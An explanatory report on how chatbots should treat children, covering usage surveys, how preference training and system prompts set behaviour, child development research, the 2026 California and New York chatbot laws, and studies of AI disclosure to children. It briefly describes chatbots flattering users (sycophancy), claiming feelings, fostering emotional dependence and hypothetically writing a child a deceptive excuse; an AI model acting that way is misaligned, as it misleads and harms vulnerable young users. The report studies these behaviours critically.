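# What prosocial values should mean for AI systems that talk with children

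## Children, chatbots and how a chatbot's behaviour is set

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by text or voice. Most current ones run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next and can therefore reply to nearly anything a user types. Minors (people under 18) use them for homework, for fun and sometimes for company. Child-facing AI is any conversational AI system that minors use, whether or not its maker built it for them.

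AI laboratories, legislatures and professional bodies have proposed how chatbots should treat children, for example by saying that they are AIs, giving a pupil a hint before an answer, or not making a lonely teenager depend on them. A proposal becomes a behavioural target once it states, concretely enough to test, how a chatbot should or should not respond. Judging a target requires some knowledge of the products, how their makers control them, and how a child of a given age understands a machine that talks.

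### The products

A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers questions and does tasks on any subject. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The user typically picks or designs a character with a name and a personality. A tutor, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, works through schoolwork with a pupil. Chatbots can also be built into toys. Gabbo, a soft toy from the American company Curio, has a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection to a language model.

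The boundaries between types of chatbot are loose. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, count ChatGPT or Claude as a companion whenever a young person uses it to talk about the day or share feelings. On that view, "companion" describes a use as much as a product, so a target that applied only to apps sold as companions would miss much of the behaviour it aims at. Different products can also run on the same language model, since a small toy company usually rents one from a large laboratory and adds a character.

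### How many minors use them, and for what

The widely quoted figure that 72% of American teenagers have used an "AI companion" comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey for the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The figure depends heavily on the definition the teenagers read first. Robb and Mann described companions as digital friends or characters, gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi thinks the numbers may be slightly inflated if teenagers took the question to cover any chatbot (reported in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*).

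A few months later, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 64% of the same age group used chatbots of any kind, with Character.AI among the examples. Companion users can hardly outnumber chatbot users. Some of the gap may come from wording, since "ever used" counts people who tried one only once, but Nesi's worry looks justified, and the 72% is probably closer to a figure for chatbots in general.

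Answers about purpose are more consistent, with 12% of all teenagers in both surveys reporting that they used the systems for emotional support. McClain and colleagues found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 47% for fun and 16% for casual conversation. A third of Robb and Mann's respondents reported some social use, including practising conversation (18%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%). In the same survey, 46% regarded the companion as a tool or program. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, after both surveys, so the mix of products has since changed.

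Younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds used them. The newest survey, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), reported use by 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. In Britain, *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, reported that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI of some kind.

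| Survey | Sample | Overall use | What counted as a companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17, April–May 2025 | 72% have used companions | Digital friends or characters, including ChatGPT or Claude in that role |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17, September–October 2025 | 64% use chatbots | No separate category |
| Ofcom | 3,426 UK children, 8–17, November 2025–February 2026 | 56% have used AI | A question about using AI "as a friend", whatever the product |
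| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children, 9–17, March 2026 | 67% have used chatbots | Examples of chatbots were all general assistants |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US children, 9–17, published October 2026 | 65% have used AI in their free time | "Chatbot or companion" as a single category |

It is harder to tell how many minors confide in these systems, partly because some percentages are of AI users and others are of all children. In the March 2026 survey, 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32% of all children in the sample. Only 13% of users did so at least weekly, or about 11% of all children. Ofcom found that 11% of AI users had treated AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", or about 6% of all children. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), Ofcom's summary of the same research, mistakenly gives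 the 11% as a share of all children. Roughly one American child in ten therefore seems to confide in AI regularly, and a larger group has tried it.

Common Sense Media found that 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings with AI, against 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), 12% of British children who use chatbots said they did so because they had nobody else to speak to. A single survey cannot establish whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness. Even so, a target that makes little difference to the average user may matter a good deal to children who are lonely or have nobody else to speak to.

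None of the five surveys in the table has figures on chatbot use by children under 8, the age group most likely to own a talking toy. The closest figure comes from *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review by Digital Wellness Lab, which reports that in 2020 a quarter of American children aged 8 and under often or sometimes interacted with a smart speaker.

### Where a chatbot's behaviour is set

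After its initial training, a language model can continue a text in almost any voice, kind or cruel, because its training text contains all of them. Several later steps, controlled by different people, make it behave like a particular assistant.

The deepest of these is training on preference judgements. Developers sample two replies to the same message, and a judge, either a paid human rater or another AI model, picks the better one. From many thousands of picks the developers train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a score *r*. In the classic form of the method, the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is

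1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot's model until its replies score higher. Nobody needs to write a rule at any point; the judges' tastes turn into the model's habits. A taste for agreement is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them beyond what the facts warrant.

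It therefore matters whose judgements are used to train a chatbot. Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a supportive conversation. In the relational version, the chatbot expressed feelings and affection and promised continued support. In the transparent version, it was kind but open about being an AI without feelings. The children more often preferred the relational version, and parents were more likely than children to choose the transparent one. A reward model trained on the children's choices would push a chatbot further towards the relational style than one trained on their parents' choices.

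The second place is a written specification, which sets out how the company wants its model to behave. It has no effect until developers use it. They can give it to raters as a marking guide, have an AI judge grade replies against it, or train the model on the text itself. A specification is the natural place for a behavioural target because it can state both the rule and the exception, and explain them.

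The developer's instructions, usually called a system prompt, come next. The maker of an app or toy places this text ahead of every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. A tutoring company can use it to tell the model to offer a hint first and give the full solution only after the pupil has tried. Changing an instruction takes minutes and needs no access to the model's training, so this is the main way for a firm that rents its model to shape how it behaves. Kim and colleagues produced both of their conversations this way, giving the same model, GPT-4.5, different prompts. However, those prompts generated finished scripts of under 180 words. The scripts are good evidence that instructions can set a tone, but only weak evidence that the tone would last through months of live conversation with a child who pushes against it.

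Filters are separate programs that check incoming messages and outgoing replies. A filter can block a sexual reply, or detect talk of suicide and display a crisis line. It typically works on one message or a short stretch of conversation, and is better at stopping a bad reply than at producing a good one.

Finally, a chatbot has product features around the model, which are ordinary software. A memory feature saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones. Notifications prompt the user to return. Other features include time limits, parental controls, a cartoon face and a chosen voice. Robb and Mann ask companies for usage limits and breaks, which training the model on replies would not provide.

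Suppose a 12-year-old writes, late at night, that the chatbot is the only one who listens. Preference training and the specification largely determine whether the model will by default promise that it will always be there or kindly ask about people the child trusts. The developer's instructions can strengthen or reverse that default, as when a companion app tells the model to play a devoted friend. An output filter might catch a claim to be human, but it would probably let "I'm always here for you" through because the sentence contains nothing forbidden. Memory determines whether the system has a record that the child wrote the same thing on each of the past nine nights. If the app sends a message the next evening to say that the character misses the child, a scheduling program sent it, regardless of how the model was trained to behave.

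A company can use training, specification and instructions to meet a target about a single reply, such as admitting to being an AI when a child asks, with a filter as a backstop. A target about a pattern over weeks, such as not fostering dependence, must also apply to the chatbot's memory and notifications, and the company has to measure behaviour across conversations. Any target that varies with age also requires an estimate of the user's age, which age assurance provides.

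### What children make of a talking machine

Young children often credit lifeless things with life, feelings or intentions, a habit the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called animism. In Piaget's interviews, children up to about six or seven tended to call anything active alive. Somewhat older children limited the word to things that move, then to things that move by themselves, and only at about eleven to animals and plants. Later experiments showed that Piaget had underestimated preschoolers, who are fairly good at telling familiar animals from familiar objects. Most children also grasp by about five that another person can believe something false, so they start school with a working idea of what a mind is, which they then apply to machines. Gökçe Şahin, in an essay on child-centred language models, argues that the same developing skills that underlie animism may lead children to humanise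 chatbots.

Talking machines are hard to classify because they can seem alive, clever or like a friend without seeming all three. Digital Wellness Lab describes a 2019 study in which Lovato and colleagues put smart speakers in the homes of 5- and 6-year-olds for two to three weeks. Eleven of the 18 children called the device alive because it could talk or sounded like a person, yet most explained its answers by saying that it looked things up. In another study in the review, of children aged 6 to 10, 93% said that a familiar digital assistant was smart and 65% that it could be a friend, but 83% thought it was fine to sell it. The children seem to have put the device in a category between person and appliance.

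Children's beliefs about assistants change gradually with age. Children aged 5 to 7 were the most likely to think assistants had feelings, thoughts and intentions, while older children tested how clever the device was. The reviewers suggest a shift at around seven, as children get better at separating fantasy from reality, though they say nobody has found a clear cut-off. Almost all of these studies used speakers and robots that conversed far less well than current chatbots. If sounding like a person was enough to make a 2019 speaker seem alive, the shift may well come at a later age with current chatbots.

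Psychologists call the way a child chooses among sources of information selective trust. In the standard experiment, one adult names familiar objects correctly and another gets them wrong, and the child then decides whom to ask about an unfamiliar object. By about four, most children favour the adult who was right before. They also lean towards people they know, and the youngest may do so even when the familiar person has made mistakes. A chatbot is usually right about things a child can check, and it becomes familiar after a few weeks, so the child's trust can carry over to questions where it is wrong. Older children can misplace their trust too. Only 35% of the 9- to 17-year-olds in the Common Sense Media survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted an AI companion's advice quite a bit or completely, against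 20% of those aged 15 to 17.

In early adolescence, from about 11, children spend more time with peers and less under their parents' supervision, puberty heightens their response to social reward and rejection, and their standing in the group starts to have real consequences. In experiments with Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant, being left out lowers adolescents' mood more than adults'. Kim and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity, together with still-developing social understanding, is one reason a warm chatbot may appeal at this age. They cite work in which some children under 15 described chatbots as friends much like their human ones. A chatbot doesn't leave the child out, and confiding in it doesn't risk the child's standing with classmates, though it may carry other risks.

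Most children in Britain get their own phone at the same age. Ofcom found that 56% of 10-year-olds and 83% of 11-year-olds had one.

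## What "prosocial" means when the user is a child

Psychologists call behaviour prosocial when it is intended to benefit another person, as in sharing, comforting or helping. A chatbot may not have intentions, so it is simpler to look at whose interests its replies serve. A chatbot is prosocial when its replies serve the interests of its user and the people around the user.

A reply can harm a child's wellbeing even if it cheers them up, because it may leave them less able to cope next time. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a synthesis of research and expert opinion on 13- to 18-year-olds, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) treats wellbeing as a capacity that includes putting up with frustration, forming one's own judgements and learning how to behave from other people's reactions, even unpleasant ones.

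### A failed test

Suppose a 12-year-old has failed a maths test that a parent has to sign, and asks a chatbot for a believable story about why the teacher hasn't handed it back.

A chatbot that simply obeyed the user would write the story. A chatbot that only had to be harmless could refuse and stop there, but the child would still have a failed test, a frightening evening ahead and perhaps a plan to forge the signature.

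If prosocial instead means obedience to parents, the chatbot would press the child to own up about the test or, if the family had linked its accounts, alert the parent itself, because nearly any parent would want to know. In most homes the worst result would be some embarrassment. But some parents hit their children over bad marks, and a chatbot that just carries out a parent's presumed wishes has no reason to find out whether this child's parents do.

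User satisfaction is easy to mistake for a child's good because companies can measure it. After a bad test result, a child would probably be happiest with a clever excuse and reassurance that the test was unfair, and might well click the thumbs-up. Training a model on those clicks would make it better at writing excuses.

A prosocial reply would decline to write the story, without lecturing. It would ask what the child expects to happen at home, help work out how to break the news, and offer to go over the questions that went wrong. If the child is afraid of a beating, that matters far more than the test, and the chatbot should help the child reach another adult. The parent's interests count too. A parent who doesn't know about the test can't help with the maths, and will trust the child less after finding out.

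Many secrets that children keep from their parents are harmless, such as a surprise party, a diary or a 16-year-old's questions about religion. How far a chatbot should go along with a child's wishes depends on the secret and the child's age.

### The argument for child-specific targets

With adults, OpenAI wants its chatbot to leave most such decisions to the user. In October 2026 it reorganised its written specification, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the agency value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

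The blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess as a decision the user has already made. By this standard, if an adult wants to keep a failed driving test from a spouse, the model should offer a word of caution at most.

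The case for treating a 12-year-old differently has four premises:

1. Minors' judgement is less mature than adults', especially when feelings or other people are involved.
2. Minors are more malleable, so repeated experiences do more to shape the people they become.
3. A minor's agreement to use a product, or to be treated in a certain way, carries less weight than an adult's.
4. Those who deal with children have a duty to act in the children's best interests.

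If all four hold, makers should hold their systems to different targets with minors than with adults.

**Judgement.** The brain systems that respond to reward and emotion mature earlier than those that control impulses and weigh long-term risks. Neugnot-Cerioli concludes that adolescents can reason well in neutral situations but are more likely to take risks when social feedback, strong feelings or immediate rewards are involved. A child who dreads a parent's reaction is reasoning under strong feelings.

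The usual objection is that a single set of rules for everyone under 18 ignores differences in maturity, since a 17-year-old may be closer to an adult of 20 than to a child of 7. It appeals to evolving capacities, the principle that a child's say in decisions grows with maturity. The principle comes from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that nearly every country except the United States has ratified. This is a good objection to uniform rules, but it doesn't refute the premise, because it assumes that younger children have less mature judgement. California and New York both passed chatbot laws in 2026 that mostly treat everyone under 18 alike. California's law has a few rules that change at 16, and New York's has none.

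**Malleability.** Adolescents learn social skills partly by getting things wrong. When a teenager's joke unexpectedly falls flat, for example, the surprise prompts them to change their behaviour. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that a chatbot that is always available and usually agreeable offers few such surprises, so heavy use could mean less practice. In the failed test example, a good excuse would spare the child an uncomfortable conversation that might have taught them something.

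This account is weakest where it applies findings about people to chatbots. The research behind it is about how adolescents learn from feedback in general, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that studies of chatbots' effects are still catching up. The synthesis filled the gap with expert consultations, a two-day workshop and an international policy discussion, which are reasonable ways to choose what to test but cannot measure harm. The same sensitivity to feedback also means that adolescents may gain more than adults from well-structured help, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation.

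Similar fears about earlier media are another reason for doubt. In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and publishers adopted a strict code in response. Decades later the researcher Carol Tilley examined Wertham's papers and found that he had altered children's accounts. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against another moral panic. The report comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. Yet even Ambrose thinks that recent child suicides and violence show a clear need for effective regulation. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence about chatbots, but they are not evidence about chatbots, which, unlike comic books, reply to children.

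When an adult picks a flattering companion app, others should normally respect that choice. American law defers less to children's choices. Minors can back out of most contracts, and websites need a parent's permission to collect personal data from children under 13. Children's preferences are also an uncertain guide to what is good for them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, 11- to 15-year-olds more often chose the chatbot that professed feelings.

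If a child cannot fully consent, perhaps a parent can consent for them, at least to some things. Ambrose argues that parental controls suit the differences between families better than a single rule. This is persuasive where sensible parents disagree, such as on whether a chatbot should remember past conversations. Parental controls help much less when a child's parents never open the settings or are themselves the problem. And few people would accept a parent's permission as a reason for a chatbot to act as a 12-year-old's romantic partner.

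**Best interests.** The Convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in decisions by courts, legislatures and welfare institutions. It binds states, so a company's duty has to come from national law or ethics. The ethical argument is that a company offering a child a confidant takes on part of a role that normally belongs to relatives, teachers or counsellors, and should accept some of its duties.

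The "best interests" standard can be misused to justify keeping almost anything from a child. The same Convention gives children a right to seek and receive information, and American law also protects their freedom of expression. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority held that a state's power to protect children does not let it restrict whatever ideas it thinks unsuitable for them, and found the evidence of harm from the games weak. It is less clear whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

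These objections apply much more strongly to rules about what a child may find out than to rules about how a chatbot behaves. A chatbot that refuses to explain what counts as abuse withholds information a teenager may urgently need, but the teenager loses no information about the world when a chatbot stops saying it is in love. The four premises therefore make a fairly good case for separate standards of conduct, provided they vary with age, and a weaker case for restricting topics.

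### Laws, company principles and expert advice

California enacted SB 243 in October 2025 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It applies to companion chatbots, defined by what they can do rather than how they are marketed. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119* (2026), describes the duties SB 243 places on operators. They must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm for all users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

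A stricter bill, AB 1064, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in the same session. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or violence. Newsom vetoed it, saying such broad restrictions might effectively ban minors from using these tools. The "foreseeably capable" standard would be very hard for a language model to meet, because it can produce almost any text if a user pushes hard enough. Newsom promised a new bill for 2026. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but dropped it after child-safety and civil-society groups objected.

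Newsom signed the new bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text, which requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen chatbot behaviours. Some are familiar from other child-protection law, such as encouraging self-harm, producing obscene material or attempting to diagnose an illness. Others concern the chatbot's manner: claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion; expressing romantic interest; claiming a special understanding of the child; encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support; and flattering out of proportion to the context. The law also sets protective defaults for memory, notifications and length of use, which only a parent can change.

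Between the committee's July 1 analysis and the bill's signing, legislators added four behaviours to the list: romantic interest, claims of special understanding, encouraging emotional reliance, and encouraging a child to evade parental controls or hide chatbot use. They also softened enforcement. They reduced independent audits from every year to every two years, with the first due by 2029, and exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. They also removed punitive damages from the remedies.

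Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, note that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that most new duties begin only on July 1. The section that deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors has no such delay, so as written, California will have neither the old three-hour reminders nor their replacements for the first half of 2027. The suicide protocol and the general duty not to mislead users into thinking they are talking to a human will remain in force.

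New York took a blunter approach. Its bill passed the state Assembly unanimously in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors from January 1, 2027. Eight of them aim at the appearance of companionship:

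- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unsolicited questions or remarks about the user's emotions, beyond a direct response
- using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before
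- deceiving minors about the system's mechanical and non-sentient nature
- any other simulation of companionship, or deception of minors, that the attorney general adds by regulation

The other four are promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging children to be secretive about the chatbot, isolate themselves or avoid help; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; and sexual content.

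The New York law also covers more products than California's. It applies to generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, with exceptions for customer service, internal business use and some narrow research or technical tools. Eichen and Leong expect California's narrower definition to cover some general assistants as well. New York's prohibition has no "reasonable measures" clause. A feature counts as unsafe if it generates the forbidden output at any point, and each violation can cost up to $25,000.

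OpenAI's principles for teenagers are older than both 2026 laws and much less specific. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: to put teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be transparent about what to expect. The general Model Spec still applies to teenagers, and these principles guide how it is applied.

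The commitments predate the five values of October 2026 and are in slight tension with them. Newsroom America quotes OpenAI calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation" of the new Spec, but the commitments put safety first for teenagers. The two are compatible if teen safety is one of the limits OpenAI sets on how users can direct the model. On that reading, the chatbot follows a teenager's wishes only as far as safety allows.

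OpenAI showed an early draft of the principles to the American Psychological Association (APA). In a statement for the announcement, APA chief executive Arthur Evans called for more protection for younger users, a balance between AI and human company, and supervision by trusted adults. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, first issued guidance on AI for children in 2020 and has since revised it. This guidance is broader and based on the Convention. In it, UNICEF asks governments and companies to support children's development, protect their privacy and explain systems in terms children can understand.

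| Statement | Force and scope | Being an AI | Closeness and flattery | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it | California law since January 2026; companion chatbots, known minors | Disclose it, and repeat every three hours | Break reminders only | Refer users in crisis to services |
| Under-18 Principles, OpenAI | Voluntary; ages 13–17 | Set clear expectations | Extra care with romantic or sexualised roleplay | Encourage offline relationships and trusted help |
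| APA statement, in OpenAI | Advice; children and adolescents | Encourage critical review of what chatbots offer | More protection for younger users | Balance AI with human interaction |
| Expert synthesis, Neugnot-Cerioli | Advice; ages 13–18 | Treat human-like cues as a design choice that affects risk | Concern about simulated intimacy and unconditional validation | Support real-world engagement |
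| SB 1119, GovBuddy | California law, most duties from July 2027; companion chatbots, under 18 | Periodic notices; no claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | No romantic interest, encouraged reliance or disproportionate praise | Don't discourage the child from taking health or safety concerns to adults |
| S. 9051-B, New York State Senate | New York law from January 2027; most chatbots, under 18 | No suggestion of being human, alive or having human emotions | No implied relationship, opinions, flattery or unsolicited emotional questions | Don't encourage isolation or avoidance of help |

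There is broad agreement that a chatbot should be honest about what it is and should not come between a child and people who can help. The two state laws and OpenAI's principles also single out self-harm and sexual content. The sharpest disagreement is over ordinary warmth. California prohibits disproportionate praise, New York prohibits flattery outright, and OpenAI's four commitments do not mention it.

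Parents also have different powers in the two states. In California they can loosen the defaults on memory and notifications, but they cannot permit any of the fourteen barred behaviours. If no parent has linked an account, the protective defaults stay on, which partly answers the worry about children whose parents never look at the settings. New York has no provision for parental consent, so a parent there could not authorise a chatbot to remember a child's anxiety from one week to the next.

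Both laws mainly list things a chatbot must not do, so they require harmlessness more than prosocial behaviour. California requires referrals to crisis services, but neither law requires a chatbot to encourage a friendship or give a hint before an answer. Such positive aims appear in the voluntary principles and the expert advice. The interests of people other than the child get even less attention in the laws. California bars chatbots from encouraging a child to cause others physical or severe emotional harm, but New York's list has no equivalent.

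Almost none of these rules cover the failed test. Both laws address secrecy about the chatbot, so neither would stop the chatbot from writing the excuse. But New York's ban on unsolicited emotional questions might stop it from asking whether the child is scared to go home. OpenAI's commitment to real-world support favors telling a parent or another adult, but its principles apply only from age 13, and the child is 12.

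### The industry's objections

The Business Council of New York State, an employers' association, opposed an earlier version of the state's bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Two of its main complaints no longer apply, because the signed law neither forbids chatbots from saying "I" nor lets individuals sue.

The Council's complaint about breadth still holds. It gave the example of a tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer", which could count as a personal opinion and perhaps as flattery. It also pointed out that the bill had no exemption for education. The signed text exempts systems for research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A tutor built on a general language model can usually respond when a pupil mentions that a grandparent has died, so it probably would not qualify.

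Critics outside the employers' lobby share part of this worry. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. That leaves it unclear where normal responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse), Gluck contrasts New York's categorical bans with California's mix of barred behaviours, risk assessments, audits and parental controls. Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, which could be true even if it is vague.

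In California, a coalition led by CalChamber, the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended duties it considered overly prescriptive and burdensome. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade group TechNet objected to the bill's overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network objected to its cost for start-ups. The final text partly addresses both objections by deleting SB 243's duties towards known minors and exempting smaller companies from audits for several years. It is still prescriptive, and lists fourteen behaviours, up from ten in the version the committee analysed.

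ITIF objects to the whole approach. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and fears a patchwork of laws that would complicate compliance without protecting children. ITIF advises against age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits and "scapegoating" sycophancy. It prefers parental controls, digital literacy, more research and a signal that parents can switch on to mark a device's user as a child. It does accept rules for conversations about suicide and for AI that offers licensed professional services.

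A patchwork of state laws is a real drawback, as the differences between California and New York show. A company could satisfy both states by following the stricter rule on each point, but following New York's rules could mean a chatbot that gives no opinions and never asks how a child is feeling unless the child raises it. Much depends on New York's attorney general, who can write regulations to carry out the law and add features to its list.

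## Telling a child that it is talking to an AI

Disclosure means telling the user that the speaker is an AI and what follows from that. A company can meet much of its legal duty to disclose by displaying one sentence at the top of the screen, but whether that sentence helps a child depends on how the child understands it.

### Hearing, repeating, understanding and acting

A disclosure might achieve four different things, and each needs its own check.

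| What the child does | How to check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hears that it is an AI | See whether the words reach the child in a usable form | The app shows a written notice to a 5-year-old who can't read |
| Repeats it | Ask the child what the speaker is | The child says "an AI" without knowing what an AI is |
| Understands what follows | Ask whether it can see the child, ever went to school, or can be wrong | The child calls it a computer and thinks it is watching |
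| Acts on it | Watch what the child does | The child knows it makes mistakes and copies its answer anyway |

The word "AI" means little to a child who has learned nothing about what a chatbot lacks and how it can be wrong. A chatbot has no body, so it can't come and help. It shares no past with the child, even if saved notes let it mention last week's football match. It also makes mistakes, which sound as confident as everything else it says.

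Children don't always act on what they understand. A 10-year-old may know that the chatbot could be wrong and still copy its answer because dinner is ready.

A child's affection for an AI is a poor test of whether the child understood the disclosure, because children also love stuffed animals that they know are toys.

### What children believe after they have heard it

Children can agree that a machine is a machine without drawing the expected conclusions. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid robot that a person secretly controlled. Over 15 minutes, the robot showed each child an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. Then an experimenter interrupted the game to put Robovie in a closet. When Robovie objected, the experimenter answered, "You're just a robot. It doesn't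 matter to you." Robovie replied that it did matter, that the remark hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the closet.

In interviews afterwards, 60% of the children said that Robovie had feelings and 77% said that it could be their friend. One child who accepted the experimenter's point said, "Robovie was just a robot and that's true, but he has like feelings."

Only 43% of the 15-year-olds thought Robovie had feelings, compared with 67% of the 9-year-olds and 70% of the 12-year-olds. Yet 52% of the 15-year-olds said they might go to Robovie for comfort if they were sad, so some would apparently take comfort from a machine they didn't think had feelings. The experiment had no group that heard the disclosure without the protest, so it can't show how much the protest weakened the disclosure's effect. A person was operating the robot, but 81% of the children rejected that suggestion.

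A much fuller disclosure did change what children believed. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 play for about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot said the same things to every child, but at 14 points an experimenter added a comment. Half the children heard harmless facts, such as ones about fairy tales, while the rest heard about things the robot lacked, such as feelings or a sense of self.

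The children remembered these explanations well. Those who heard them rated how alive the robot seemed at 1.79 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 in the other group. Their trust in the robot was also lower, but by a smaller margin, at 3.89 compared with 4.33. Closeness was 3.75 compared with 3.89, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In several earlier studies, children who had learned that a robot was mechanical, or had even watched someone program it, still credited it with feelings. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children see no contradiction in something being built and having a mind. If so, calling something a machine doesn't tell a child whether it has feelings, and a disclosure has to spell out the important consequences of being a machine.

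In that experiment a person gave the explanations, partly because the researchers expected children to find a person more credible than a robot. *Transparent robots* (2023) tested 276 children aged 8 to 10 with a robot that described its own limits, and this time both closeness and trust fell. The two experiments can't be compared directly, but children evidently take in what a machine tells them about itself.

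The best evidence on whether children act on a disclosure comes from *Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children*, a thesis at the Technical University of Valencia (Escobar Planas, 2024). In the study, 49 Italian and Spanish children, aged 6 to 7 or 10 to 11, made up a story with one of two voice assistants. The ordinary version chatted like a commercial product and said it was glad to be there. The other, called Gabo, opened with a speech of about 200 words in English translation. It said that it was a machine, was not alive, had no feelings, and did only what its makers had created it to do. Before the session, each child received a password in a "top secret" envelope and was told that nobody should ask for it, and at the end the assistant asked for it.

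Gabo's speech made children less likely to think the assistant was alive (23%, against 52% with the ordinary version) or had feelings (25%, against 75%). But there was no significant difference in whether children thought the assistant could be a friend (81% overall), would tell it a secret (65%) or revealed the password (63%).

The children seem not to have acted on what they understood, though the password was a weak test. It belonged to the experiment, and some children thought handing it over was part of the task. One older child said they wouldn't tell the assistant a secret, because everything gets shared with others, but gave it the password because nothing in it seemed worth hiding, which is a reasonable distinction. With 49 children, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

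Gabo's speech was also muddled on privacy. It warned that when Gabo "thinks" something, other people may be able to look at it, but a child needs to know that other people may see what the child says. The gap in beliefs about feelings may also come partly from the ordinary version's false claim to be happy, since two children who used that version said it must have feelings because it had told them so. Gabo differed from the ordinary version in other ways, such as asking for an adult's consent and using simpler language.

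These machines all followed scripts, and there is still little research on language models. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged 5 and 6 told stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4. The children credited Fluffo with fewer human capacities than their parents, but rated it fairly highly on perceiving (such as seeing and hearing) and knowing (such as understanding and learning). Some of this was reasonable, since a microphone did pick up their voices. The study doesn't test disclosure, because the researchers introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, but it suggests that a young child needs to be told what the chatbot can and can't perceive.

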